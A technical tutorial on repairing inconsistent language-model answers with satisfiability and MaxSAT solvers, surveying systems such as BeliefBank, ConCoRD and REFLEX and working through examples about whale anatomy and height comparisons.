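# Repairing inconsistent language model answers with a satisfiability solver

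## Why plausible answers can be impossible to hold together

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. People mostly use one by asking it questions, and it answers each question more or less afresh, so nothing guarantees that its answers about the same thing are consistent. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) give an example in *BeliefBank*. The question-answering model they used said that swallows have gills, although it had also said that a swallow is not a fish. When they repeated the question and included that earlier answer, the model answered no.

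One remedy is to leave the model unchanged and use another program to check and repair its answers. A satisfiability solver takes a list of logical statements and decides whether they can all be true at once. Given a model's answers and some rules about the subject, it can prove that the answers cannot all be right. A related kind of solver can then find the smallest set of answers to withdraw so that the rest are consistent.

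Repairing inconsistent answers needs a solver because answers can be compatible in pairs and still be impossible together. Suppose a model says that Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cal, and Cal is taller than Ana. Any two of these answers are consistent. The first two, for example, give the order Ana, Ben, Cal. But all three together would make Ana taller than herself. The same kind of loop can include any number of people. With ten people, any nine of the ten answers are consistent, but all ten together are not. A check on pairs, or on groups of any fixed size, will therefore miss some of these conflicts, so the check has to cover the whole set of answers.

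The usual ways of improving a model's answers do not ensure that its answers to different questions are consistent with each other. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) describe several of these methods in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. One is to sample several lines of reasoning for a question and take the majority answer. This often improves accuracy on that question, but the vote is taken separately for each question rather than on the whole set of answers. Another is to show the model its earlier answers before each new question, which can carry an early mistake into all the later answers.

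### The logical vocabulary

A solver needs the three height comparisons expressed as atoms, which are statements it treats as simply true or false without analyzing their content. Let AB be the atom "Ana is taller than Ben", BC "Ben is taller than Cal" and CA "Cal is taller than Ana". A literal is an atom or its negation, such as AB or "not AB". Each yes or no answer from the model is recorded as one literal, called a commitment. An answer of "unknown" adds no commitment. Here the commitments are AB, BC and CA.

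The solver doesn't use the meaning of an atom, so it can't infer that "taller than" never forms a cycle. That fact must be added separately as a clause, which is a set of literals joined by "or". The clause is "not AB or not BC or not CA", which means at least one of the three atoms is false.

A set of literals and clauses is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the atoms makes all of them true. Three atoms allow eight assignments. Only one makes AB, BC and CA all true, and it makes the clause false, so the three commitments and the clause together are unsatisfiable. Without the commitment to CA, the set is satisfiable, because setting AB and BC to true and CA to false makes everything that remains true.

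A repair must satisfy every hard clause but may break soft clauses, each of which has a weight. The clause about the ring is hard because it follows from what "taller" means. The model's answers are soft because any of them could be a mistake. MaxSAT is the problem of satisfying all the hard clauses while breaking soft clauses of the least total weight. If each of the three height answers has weight 1, the least total weight is 1, and dropping any one of them achieves it, so the choice between them is open unless the weights differ.

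*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) briefly describes how modern solvers work. The solver picks an atom, tries a value for it, and works out which other values that choice forces. For example, if every literal in a clause but one is already false, the last one has to be true. When two forced values conflict, the solver traces the conflict back to the choices that caused it, adds a new clause that excludes that combination, and backtracks. It continues until every clause holds or there are no choices left to undo. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it also gives an assignment, which anyone can check clause by clause. A result of "unsatisfiable" means that no possible assignment works, and with 30 atoms there are more than a billion of them.

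Both guarantees apply only to the clauses as written, so if someone writes a rule down wrongly, the solver gives a correct answer to the wrong problem. Solving can also be slow. With three literals per clause, the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, although solvers handle many large ones in practice. With at most two literals per clause, known methods are fast on every instance.

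### A whale with four answers

A slightly more complex example, in the style of Kassner and colleagues' animal facts, has four atoms about whales (mammal, fish, gills and lungs) and four hard rules that connect them.

- Nothing is both a mammal and a fish: "not mammal or not fish".
- A fish has gills: "not fish or gills".
- A mammal has lungs: "not mammal or lungs".
- Nothing has both gills and lungs: "not gills or not lungs".

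The rules about what a fish or a mammal has take the form "if A then B". Such a rule fails only when A is true and B is false, which is exactly the case that the clause "not A or B" excludes. The rules have exceptions, such as lungfish, which have both gills and lungs, but they hold for whales. Kassner and colleagues allowed for exceptions by giving the rules weights too, so that breaking one was penalized but still possible.

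Suppose a model answers four questions, and each answer comes with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model favours it.

| Question | Answer | Confidence | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a whale a mammal? | yes | 0.9 | mammal |
| Is a whale a fish? | yes | 0.6 | fish |
| Does a whale have gills? | no | 0.7 | not gills |
| Does a whale have lungs? | yes | 0.8 | lungs |

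None of these commitments is unusual in a model's output, since people have long called whales fish, often in writing. But no assignment of truth values satisfies all four rules and all four commitments. A mammal cannot be a fish, and a fish must have gills, which the model has said whales lack.

The system repairs such a set in a loop. It queries the model and records each yes or no as a commitment, then uses the solver to check the commitments against the rules. If they are satisfiable together, the system keeps the answers. If not, it locates the conflict by getting from the solver an unsatisfiable core, a subset that is already contradictory. It then retracts enough commitments to make the rest satisfiable; for the whale, withdrawing "fish" is enough. Finally, it must tell the user something about the question whose answer it withdrew.

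Working systems differ in whether the model or the solver chooses what to change. Salla and colleagues check for conflicts after every answer. When they find one, they show the model the conflicting commitments and let it propose a repair, which they accept only if the solver finds the result satisfiable. Kassner and colleagues collected answers in batches and let a MaxSAT solver choose what to change. They called the stored answers "beliefs", but "commitments" is more cautious because it leaves open whether a model has beliefs.

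### Why the model does not check itself

Asking the model whether its own answers fit together would be simpler than using a solver, but some of the evidence against doing so looks damning. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) asked five open models to judge whether formulas were satisfiable. Meta's Llama3-70B scored 0.526 on satisfiable formulas and 0.159 on unsatisfiable ones. It claimed that a solution existed in 80% of its completed answers on the unsatisfiable formulas.

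The authors chose difficulty levels separately for each model so that its accuracy fell between 30% and 90%, and the 0.526 is partly a product of that selection. The gap between the two scores is harder to explain away, because Llama3-70B did far worse on the unsatisfiable formulas even though their marking was easier. A correct verdict was enough on those, whereas on satisfiable formulas the model had to supply an assignment that a solver then verified. Its written reasoning may explain the gap, since in the wrong answers it kept trying candidate assignments when the task was to show that every candidate fails.

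But in the same study, the two Qwen3 models, which are much smaller than Llama3-70B, solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas. Llama3-70B also improved when Sourav and Balwani reran its failures with a prompt telling it to split into cases and look for contradictions. Its accuracy went from 13.3% to 85.0%, while a plain request to try again gave 10.0%. However, the prompt warned that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and they used it only on formulas that a solver had already certified as unsatisfiable. It remains unknown how many satisfiable formulas the prompt would lead the model to wrongly call unsatisfiable.

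Zhang and colleagues designed a test that a model cannot pass by always giving the same answer. They took unsatisfiable formulas with three literals per clause and made a small edit to each, such as negating one literal, to get a satisfiable twin. A pair counts only if the model gets both formulas right. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but no correct pairs, and random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right at 25 variables (a variable is the same as an atom) and 35% at 50 variables. Only about a fifth of the runs at 50 variables finished before timing out, so the second figure is weak evidence about the model's ability. Models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20% at 25 variables or more. On formulas with two literals per clause, GPT-5 still did well up to 50 variables, the largest size in that experiment.

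The rules in the whale example are all two-literal clauses. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) built contradictions from such clauses in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. Each contradiction was a chain of rules in which a statement implies its own negation and the negation implies the statement. They wrote each rule as a plain sentence and asked reasoning models whether all the rules could be true together. The share of correct verdicts for chains of different lengths was as follows:

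| Model | 5 clauses | 10 clauses | 50 clauses | 100 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.7% | 95.0% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 81.7% | 76.7% |

The whale example has eight clauses if each commitment counts as one, and at about that size the better two models are nearly always right. Llama-3.3-70B is nearly always wrong, again because it answers "satisfiable" almost regardless of the problem. The other models make more errors as the problems get longer. Wording also affects accuracy. When Es-sebbani and colleagues had the rules rewritten as short narrative passages, accuracy dropped by about 25 points across their experiments.

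Stronger models can solve harder problems before they start to fail. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models fail on satisfiability problems from the third level of difficulty onwards, while GPT-5 Pro has a perfect record up to the sixth. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models, on 329 combinatorial problems posed in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether a solution existed in 79.0% of them unaided, and in 94.2% when it could write code and call a solver. When an answer of "yes" also had to include a valid solution, the scores were 66.9% and 80.9%. These scores are low partly because the set includes only problems that at least one leading model had failed. Models also now err in both directions. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning, got only 16.8% of the unsatisfiable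 problems right, but some models failed to find an existing solution and concluded that there was none.

Only some models collapse as Llama3-70B did, mostly older ones or ones that answer without much reasoning, so the case for a solver should not rest on that failure. A strong current model will probably give the right verdict on a handful of short rules, and newer models will presumably manage longer lists. I would not expect this to make the solver redundant, because a model's verdict on its own answers is one more answer, produced in the same way as the ones in question, and it can be wrong without any outward sign. Its errors are also hard to predict. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) reports that rewriting a formula in a logically equivalent form could sharply change one model's verdicts, and that the effort a solver needed on a formula did not reliably predict whether a model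 would judge it correctly. One therefore cannot simply keep the hard formulas for the solver and leave the easy ones to the model.

### Consistent answers can still be false

Even a perfect consistency check establishes only whether the answers can all be true together, not whether they are accurate. Whales are mammals, have lungs, have no gills and are not fish, so the model in the example got three of its four answers right but was inconsistent. A model that answered yes to fish and gills and no to mammal and lungs would satisfy all four rules. Although every answer would be false, the solver would return "satisfiable".

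If the rules are true of whales, a set of entirely true answers about whales always passes the check, because the facts satisfy the rules. An "unsatisfiable" result therefore proves that at least one answer or rule is false. False answers can also satisfy the rules, so a "satisfiable" result does not prove that the answers are true.

Kassner and colleagues therefore measured accuracy and consistency separately. They measured accuracy by comparing the stored answers with the correct labels. To measure consistency, they took all the rules whose "if" part the system accepts and computed the share whose "then" part it also accepts. This share shows how consistent the answers are, whereas the solver only gives a yes or no. A "not both" rule counts twice, once in each direction. Five such rules apply in the whale example. Three fail (mammal to not fish, fish to not mammal, fish to gills) and two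 hold (mammal to lungs, lungs to not gills), so consistency is 0.4, while three-quarters of the answers are correct. The model that takes a whale for a fish in every respect has a consistency of 1, but none of its answers are correct.

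## Turning answers and rules into clauses

The answers and rules in the whale example were already in logical form. A working system has to translate them from ordinary sentences, and it can make mistakes that the solver cannot detect. If the system records "not gills" when the model's answer was that whales have gills, the solver will search for conflicts with an answer the model never gave.

### Recording a yes or a no

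The simplest approach is to ask only questions whose answers are already literals. Kassner and colleagues did this in their 2021 system, BeliefBank, by writing every question as a short statement, such as "a poodle is a dog", and making the model answer yes or no. The statement served as the atom, and the model's confidence became the weight of the soft clause, so the solver could overrule a yes with confidence 0.9 for a penalty of 0.9. The rules used the same statements, word for word, so the system could always match a rule to the answers it applied to.

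The weakness of this approach is the model's confidence, because some models answer yes too easily. The model in BeliefBank accepted false statements such as "a poodle is a bathroom". It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

One safeguard is to ask about the negation as well. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero". They therefore trusted a verdict only if the model gave the opposite verdict on the negated statement. For a statement that passed this test as true, they computed the weight from both replies:

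weight = (p − q) / (p + q)

Here p is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked about the statement, and q is the same probability for its negation. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the weight is 0.8. If q rises to 0.4 and p stays the same, the weight falls to about 0.38. If "true" is more probable than "false" for both the statement and its negation, the statement fails the test.

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) handles the same problem without discarding anything. Its system, REFLEX, treats a statement and its negated sentence as two separate atoms, s and t, and queries the model about both. It then adds the soft clauses "s or t" and "not s or not t", which together express that exactly one of them should be true. If the model labels both true, the solver selects which to give up, taking into account all the model's other answers.

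Many questions, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", can't be answered with yes or no. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) handles these with a system called ConCoRD. It takes the language model's few most likely answers to each question and uses a small second model to turn each question and answer into a statement. Each statement becomes an atom, and a hard rule requires exactly one statement per question to be true. In the paper's example, the model's most likely answer for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi. These two statements contradict each other, so the solver keeps Tbilisi for Georgia and switches Afghanistan to the model's second most likely answer, Kabul.

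### Case files and the third answer

In their 2026 benchmark, Salla and colleagues let the model answer "unknown". Each of the 390 problems is a case file, which is a set of written facts and rules such as a meeting schedule or an access policy, and the model answers about five questions on it. For each question it chooses one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
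| Entailed | The case file proves the statement | the atom |
| Contradicted | The case file refutes the statement | the negated atom |
| Unknown | The case file does neither | nothing |

The labels contain more information than the literals the system makes from them. Suppose a file includes the rule that every nurse on the night shift has a key and the fact that Ana is a nurse on the night shift. The right label for "Ana has a key" is "entailed". A model that answers "unknown" is wrong, but its answer adds no commitment for the solver to check. If the file contains nothing about Ben, a model that labels "Ben has a key" as "entailed" is also wrong, but the resulting literal passes the check because it is compatible with the file.

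To get the literal, Salla and colleagues send the model a second prompt after it has answered, containing the case file, the question, and the model's label and reasoning. If the label was "entailed", the model names the key atom that must be true. If it was "contradicted", the model names the atom that must be false, and if it was "unknown", it writes "NONE". The model does this once, with its output set to be as repeatable as possible.

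The system then has to recognize when two extracted atoms mean the same thing. A solver has no access to the atoms' meanings, so it could accept "Ana is taller than Ben" and reject "Ben is shorter than Ana". The system must also avoid merging statements that differ. If "bat" means an animal in one answer and sports equipment in another, a merged atom can produce a conflict between two correct answers. Kassner and colleagues left very ambiguous words out of BeliefBank, giving "bat" as an example.

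Polarity, or whether a sentence affirms or denies the atom, causes similar trouble. Salla and colleagues match names by comparing strings and detect polarity with simple heuristics, such as looking for negation keywords. This should work on "a whale does not have gills". It would be harder with "whales lack gills", which contains no "not", or "no whale is without lungs", which uses two negations to affirm that whales have lungs.

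Some questions do not correspond to a plain atom. Salla and colleagues mention "Can Employee X be assigned to Project A while maintaining resource constraints?", from which the model may extract variables that do not belong. The word "can" is a further difficulty, because the question asks whether an assignment is possible, but the atom "X works on Project A" states that it happens. If the employee could take any one of three projects but not all three, answering yes for each project would be correct, but the solver would report a conflict.

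### How often extraction goes wrong

Salla and colleagues had two annotators compare extracted commitments with the answers they came from, and counted an extraction as correct only if both approved it. They report an overall accuracy of 92.75%, but the underlying figures are not quite consistent with each other.

| Domain | Accuracy as printed | Count as printed | What the count gives |
|---|---|---|---|
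| Relational | 95% | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Temporal | 92% | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Policies and rules | 93% | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Underspecified | 91% | 36 of 40 | 90.0% |

The text describes a sample of 100 cases, 25 from each domain, but the table gives counts out of 40 for each. Accuracies of 91%, 93% and 95% are impossible with 25 cases, because each case is worth four percentage points. They don't all fit 40 cases either, since 36 correct is 90%, not 91%, and 37 correct appears once as 92% and once as 93%. The overall accuracy of 92.75% is the average of the four printed percentages. The counts total 148 of 160, or 92.5%, and the eight failures in 100 mentioned in the text would give 92%.

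These discrepancies hardly change the estimate, but they leave it unclear how many cases the annotators examined. If they examined 100, sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%.

If the 92.75% accuracy applies to each extraction separately and errors are independent, the chance that five extractions are all correct is 0.9275 to the fifth power, or about 69%. Nearly a third of sets of five questions would then contain at least one literal that misrepresents the model's answer. Such an error can create a conflict where there was none, and the repair may then withdraw a correct answer. It can also hide a real conflict.

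Salla and colleagues are less worried because they report that every extraction failure made the system fall back to "unknown". This is easy to explain for four of the eight failures, where the model had added spurious variables, which can make the solver reject the input. But three failures were missing atoms and one was an ambiguous polarity. These can produce a well-formed literal, which the solver will accept unless it conflicts with other constraints. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the fallback outside this small sample.

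### Rules that people collected

Writing a known rule as a clause is mechanical. A rule with several conditions, "if A and B then C", becomes "not A or not B or C", by the same reasoning as for a single condition. A general rule such as "if X is a dog then X has a tail" contains a placeholder, which the kind of solver described so far can't use, so the system makes a copy of the rule for each thing it asks about, such as a poodle. Finding the right rules is much harder, and the early systems differ mainly in how they found them.

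For BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues picked 121 common concepts and looked them up in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that contains triples such as (dog, HasA, tail). They used a template to turn the triples into rules such as "if X is a dog then X has a tail", and people removed the rules that were factually wrong. This gave 1,836 implications.

They derived the exclusions, such as "nothing is both a dog and a bird", from ConceptNet and from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They treated any two concepts directly below the same broader concept as mutually exclusive. This works well for kinds of animal but not for nouns such as "teacher" and "parent", which could both sit below "person" even though many people are both. Each of the 388 exclusive pairs has two rules, one for each direction, which brings the total to 2,612 rules. The two directions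 produce the same clause, so the solver needs only 2,224 distinct clauses. Mitchell and colleagues, who reused the dataset a year later, put the number of rules at 4,060.

Every one of these rules contains a negated atom, so setting all the atoms to false satisfies them all, and only the model's own yes answers count against doing so. Kassner and colleagues therefore added weaker rules that run in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail then X is a dog or a cat or ...", which lists all the animals in the data that have tails. The solver then incurs a penalty if it accepts that X has a tail but rejects every animal on the list.

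Anyone can read and correct a collected list, but its coverage is limited. BeliefBank's facts concern 85 animals and plants, and a system for medicine or tax law would need a new collection.

### Rules from an entailment model

ConCoRD replaces the list with a second model that performs natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. ConCoRD runs this model on pairs of candidate answers. If A entails B, it adds the clause "not A or B", and if they contradict each other, it adds "not A or not B".

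These clauses are soft, with weights that depend on the entailment model's confidence. ConCoRD scores a set of answers by multiplying factors, and breaking a relation with probability p multiplies the score by 1 − p. A MaxSAT solver adds the weights of broken clauses instead, so the relation's weight is −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.99. ConCoRD drops relations below a chosen confidence, and another setting determines how much the relations count relative to the original model's confidence. Mitchell and colleagues had to tune both settings for each task, and the best entailment model also varied by task.

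This method doesn't need a collection of rules, so it can work on subjects for which nobody has written any. In one test, the estimated relations led to more accurate answers than BeliefBank's rules did. However, the method compares only pairs of answers. Mitchell and colleagues open with the example of a model that answers that a sparrow is a bird, that a bird has feet and that a sparrow does not have feet. No two of these answers contradict each other on their wording alone. The method can still catch the problem if the entailment model has learned that birds have feet, because it may then classify being a bird and having no feet as contradictory. No such background knowledge applies to Ana, Ben and Cal, so a correct entailment model finds no contradiction in any pair, and the method never gives the solver the necessary three-literal clause.

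### Rules that the model writes itself

Kassner and colleagues had already suggested in the BeliefBank paper that a system could ask the model for the rules too, with questions such as "Can an entity be an animal and a plant?" They expected this to save manual work and add noise. REFLEX, two years later, put the idea into practice. It starts from a possible answer, written as a statement, and builds what its authors call a belief graph:

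1. It asks the model whether the statement is true and records the reply with its confidence.
2. It writes the negated statement and links the two in the way described earlier.
3. It asks the model for premises that together would establish the statement.
4. It asks whether these premises really imply the statement, and uses the confidence of the reply as the weight of the rule.
5. It repeats the procedure for each premise and for the negated statement, up to a fixed depth.

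One of the REFLEX questions is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. The model answered yes for both and assigned higher confidence to the spider. When REFLEX prompted it for reasons why a giraffe would give live birth, the model generated "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". The rule that combines them has two conditions, so its clause has three literals, and a method limited to constraints between pairs of statements could not express it. The graphs average more than 350 nodes per question, counting both statements and rules.

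The fourth step guards against some bad rules by giving little weight to those that the model generated but does not endorse when asked. It does little about bad rules that the model endorses. In one case, the model concluded that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 10% of the errors to bad rules and about 30% to missing rules. In one missing-rule error, the system was asked which organ a human cannot survive losing and chose a lung over the liver, because it never generated the rule that a person with two lungs can live with one.

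*Maieutic Prompting*, published the year before REFLEX, also has the model produce explanations but never asks it to confirm the rules. It prompts the model to complete both "True, because" and "False, because", then has it explain each completion in the same way. A branch ends when it reaches a statement that passes the negation test, and the method cuts off branches that don't reach one within two levels. The rules come from each explanation's position in the resulting tree. For example, when asked whether Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, the model completes "False, because" with "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek". The method turns this into the rule "if Kirk is a character in Star Trek, he is not part of Star Wars".

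Jung and colleagues weighted such a rule by how likely the model is to write the explanation. They divided the probability of generating it after "False" by the sum of its probabilities after "False" and after "True". This ratio measures how strongly the explanation is associated with the answer. A model might well write an explanation after "because" but answer no when asked whether one implies the other, and the method would not detect this.

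In their main experiments, Jung and colleagues replaced these rules with a separate entailment model that compared all pairs of statements in the tree, as in ConCoRD. Each relation it found became a clause of weight 1. They made the change because the original rules connect an explanation only with the statement it explains, and so miss conflicts between branches. The criticism that nobody confirmed the rules with the model therefore applies more to the method's first version than to the version that produced the reported results.

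All of these systems used models that are now several generations old, from T5 variants with at most 11 billion parameters to an early GPT-3. Current models would probably write fewer absurd rules, but the different ways of obtaining rules would still have different weaknesses. Pairwise checks would still miss conflicts among three statements when any two of them are consistent, and a model's confirmation of its own rule would still not be independent evidence that the rule is correct.

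### Rules from a case file

Salla and colleagues avoid most of these problems because their rules are part of the task. Each case file comes with a formal version of its premises, and the model's answers must be consistent with it. A policy that only managers may open the safe is itself the standard for a correct answer. Unlike a rule about mammals, it has no unknown exceptions, so rules like this can be hard constraints.

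The form of the rules depends on the subject. For relational puzzles, they are ordinary clauses. For policies, the system replaces each general statement with all its instances. With three managers and four safes, a rule about every manager and every safe becomes twelve clauses. Schedules involve numbers, which are cumbersome to express with atoms alone, so Salla and colleagues use an SMT solver, a satisfiability solver that also handles conditions such as "meeting A ends before meeting B starts" as arithmetic.

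Salla and colleagues have some evidence that the formal version means the same as the text. Human annotators labelled the questions from the text, and the paper compares these labels with the answers a solver derived from the formal version. The two agreed in all 50 of the case files compared.

But if the formal version is correct and complete, the solver could answer the questions itself. A statement is entailed exactly when the premises and its negation are unsatisfiable together, contradicted when the premises and the statement itself are unsatisfiable together, and unknown otherwise. The language model would only need to translate the question. The benchmark is useful for measuring how consistent models are, and it shows what repair can do when the rules are reliable. In most practical uses, nobody has formalized the file beforehand, so the rules have to come from one of the less reliable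 sources.

### When a rule should be soft

The giraffe example in REFLEX depends on the statement that mammals give live birth, which is true of giraffes but false of the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs. Suppose a system contains the rule as the clause "not mammal or live birth", and a model correctly answers that the platypus is a mammal (confidence 0.9) and that it does not give live birth (0.8). If the rule is hard, the system cannot keep both answers. Withdrawing the second gives up less confidence, so the system loses a true answer because of a false rule.

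Now suppose the rule is soft, with a weight of 0.7. The penalty for breaking it is 0.7, which is less than the 0.8 for withdrawing the answer, so the solver keeps both answers. The rule can still correct mistakes elsewhere. If the model answers with high confidence that a giraffe is a mammal, but with a confidence of only 0.6 that giraffes do not give live birth, the solver withdraws the second answer because the penalty for doing so is smaller than the penalty for breaking the rule.

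This works only if the weight is right. If the model's confidence in the platypus answer had been 0.65, the soft rule would have removed that true answer, as the hard one did. Ideally, each rule's weight would reflect how often the rule has exceptions, but BeliefBank used only two weights, one for the implications and exclusions and one for the backward rules. Kassner and colleagues chose them by testing different values on 1,072 facts about seven animals and plants and keeping those that gave the most accurate results.

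Exceptions can distort the scoring as well. In BeliefBank, people labelled only the facts that did not follow from other facts, and Kassner and colleagues derived the remaining labels by applying the rules. They call these labels "silver" because the rules don't hold for everything. If "mammals give live birth" were among the rules, the platypus would get the label "gives live birth", and a system that enforced the rule would score a point for a false answer.

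A rule can safely be hard if no set of true answers could break it. The rule about the height comparisons is one example. The rules of a case file are another, because the task defines them as true. For multiple-choice questions, REFLEX has a hard rule that at least one option is correct and a soft rule that at most one is. The second rule is soft because some questions have more than one correct option. For example, "What could fill a beach ball?" offers both oxygen and water, and either would do.

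Another way to deal with the platypus is to write the exception into the rule. Egg-laying mammals are called monotremes, so "not mammal or monotreme or live birth" can be a hard clause. The system then has to ask the model one more question, whether the platypus is a monotreme, and somebody has to know all the exceptions in advance. This is realistic for a short policy but rarely for everyday knowledge.

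Making every rule soft is also risky, because weak rules can add up. BeliefBank's model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed that answer. Several rules weakly supported the change, since rats have tails and, according to the model's answers, catch mice. Together they outweighed both the original answer and the much stronger rule that a rat is not a feline. Making that stronger rule hard would have prevented the mistake.

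### Asking for a graph instead

Current models can write code and formulas, so one could ask a model to read a text and write out the whole weighted MaxSAT problem, with atoms, clauses and weights. Steve Huntsman tried this with language models for legal and political arguments. In the slides of a 2025 talk, Huntsman calls it "very finicky" and says that it was easier to ask the model several times for a weighted graph. This is one researcher's experience, reported without figures, and it predates the current models. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) also points out, more generally, that systems that translate text into formulas can make parsing errors and cannot resolve an ambiguity once the formula exists.

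*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) uses a coherence graph. Each statement is a point, and a line between two statements has a weight from −1 (completely inconsistent) to 1 (completely consistent). Huntsman prompts the model to find related pairs of statements and rate each pair's consistency from 0 to 10, ignoring whether either statement is true. A program then rescales the ratings.

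Repetition makes the result more stable. In the first example, Huntsman ran the prompt five times, kept the pairs that appeared in most runs and averaged their ratings. One pair got 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which is a fairly clear inconsistency. Another appeared in only three of the five runs, with ratings of 10, 5 and 6. He now uses 25 to 50 runs and takes the median, because a few stray ratings hardly affect it.

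The program then divides the statements into an accepted and a rejected group. The coherence of a division is the negative of the sum of the weights on the lines between the groups, so it is high when inconsistent statements are in different groups. Finding the most coherent division is a standard problem called maximum cut. It is hard in general, but for small graphs a program can try every division.

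For the whale, the four rules suggest a graph with lines of weight 1 between mammal and lungs and between fish and gills, and lines of weight −1 between mammal and fish and between gills and lungs. Putting mammal and lungs in one group and fish and gills in the other cuts the two negative lines, which gives a coherence of 2. Moving gills to the first group lowers the coherence to 0, because the division then cuts one negative and one positive line.

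The best division does not determine which group to accept. Accepting fish and gills gives the same coherence as accepting mammal and lungs, because the graph contains only relations between statements and no evidence for any of them. Huntsman chooses the group that contains a statement he considers established. In his example, he took six statements about ending the war in Ukraine from the televised meeting between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in February 2025. The best of the 32 possible divisions, with a coherence of 1.5, separates three statements in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire from three about Russia's record of breaking agreements. He accepted the second group because it includes the only statement he regarded as an observation, that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and has repeatedly broken agreements. Huntsman and Thomas note that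 the equivalent in a MaxSAT problem is a hard clause containing only that statement's atom.

They also tested how well models construct such graphs. They generated 76 random graphs with 5 to 23 statements and wrote sentences to match. An inconsistent pair, for example, became "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". The models had to recover the graph from the sentences. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best models in the test, scored 0.90 on graphs with few connections and 0.69 on graphs with many, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. These artificial sentences are much clearer than real arguments, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models would handle transcripts of political meetings.

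A coherence graph is easier to obtain than a set of clauses partly because it contains less information. A line has no direction, so "a fish has gills" and "whatever has gills is a fish" look the same, although young salamanders have gills and are not fish. A division scores on a negative line only if it accepts exactly one of the two statements, whereas the clause "not mammal or not fish" also allows both to be false, as they are for a sparrow. Lines also connect only two statements, so the ordinary graph for Ana, Ben and Cal has no negative line, and its most coherent division accepts all three comparisons. Huntsman and Thomas propose a more general structure for relations between three or more statements.

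## Finding which answers conflict

When a solver reports that a model's answers and the rules are unsatisfiable together, at least one answer or rule must be wrong, but the result doesn't identify which. To repair the answers, the system needs a short list of the ones that conflict.

### Switching answers on and off

The usual way to list conflicting answers is to give the solver the rules and the answers separately. The system adds the rules permanently as clauses and passes the answers as assumptions, which are literals that the solver treats as true for one call only. The system can switch an answer off by leaving its literal out of the next call. If the rules and the assumptions are unsatisfiable together, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the assumptions that cannot all be true under the rules.

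The documentation of PySAT, a Python library that gives access to many satisfiability solvers, contains a small example. The rules are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", and the assumptions are A, B, C and "not D". The solver returns the core A and "not D", because A forces B, C and D, which contradicts "not D". It leaves out B and C because the conflict arises without assuming them.

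Rules can have switches too. To make "not fish or gills" optional, the system adds a new atom s and stores the clause "not s or not fish or gills". Assuming s turns the rule on. Without that assumption, the solver can set s to false, which satisfies the clause whatever the values of fish and gills. *Solving with assumptions*, a guide to another Python library, CPMpy, describes these extra atoms as switches for constraints.

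Assumptions also save work when the system makes many similar calls, because the solver can reuse the clauses it learned in earlier calls. However, according to PySAT's documentation, the learned clauses tend to be longer and can make each call harder.

### Shrinking the core

A core may not be minimal, which means that removing one of its answers can still leave a contradiction. CPMpy's documentation says this about the cores it returns. For the whale, a solver could correctly return all four commitments. *Computing Small Unsatisfiable Cores in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2014) describes a way to reduce the core with little computation by running the solver on it again and repeating until it stops shrinking. This often helps but doesn't guarantee a minimal core.

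Deletion does guarantee one. PySAT includes a simple version, which works as follows:

1. Start with a list of commitments that is unsatisfiable together with the rules.
2. Leave out the first commitment and call the solver on the rest.
3. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, discard that commitment for good. If the rest is satisfiable, put it back.
4. Do the same with each of the other commitments in turn.

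With m commitments on the list, this takes m solver calls. One pass is enough because removing commitments from a satisfiable set never makes it unsatisfiable. If the list was satisfiable without "fish" when "fish" was tested, it will stay satisfiable without "fish" after further deletions, so "fish" doesn't need to be tested again.

Here is the procedure on the whale answers, with the four rules in force throughout:

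| Left out | Rest of the list | Solver's verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | fish, not gills, lungs | unsatisfiable | discard "mammal" |
| fish | not gills, lungs | satisfiable | keep "fish" |
| not gills | fish, lungs | unsatisfiable | discard "not gills" |
| lungs | fish | satisfiable | keep "lungs" |

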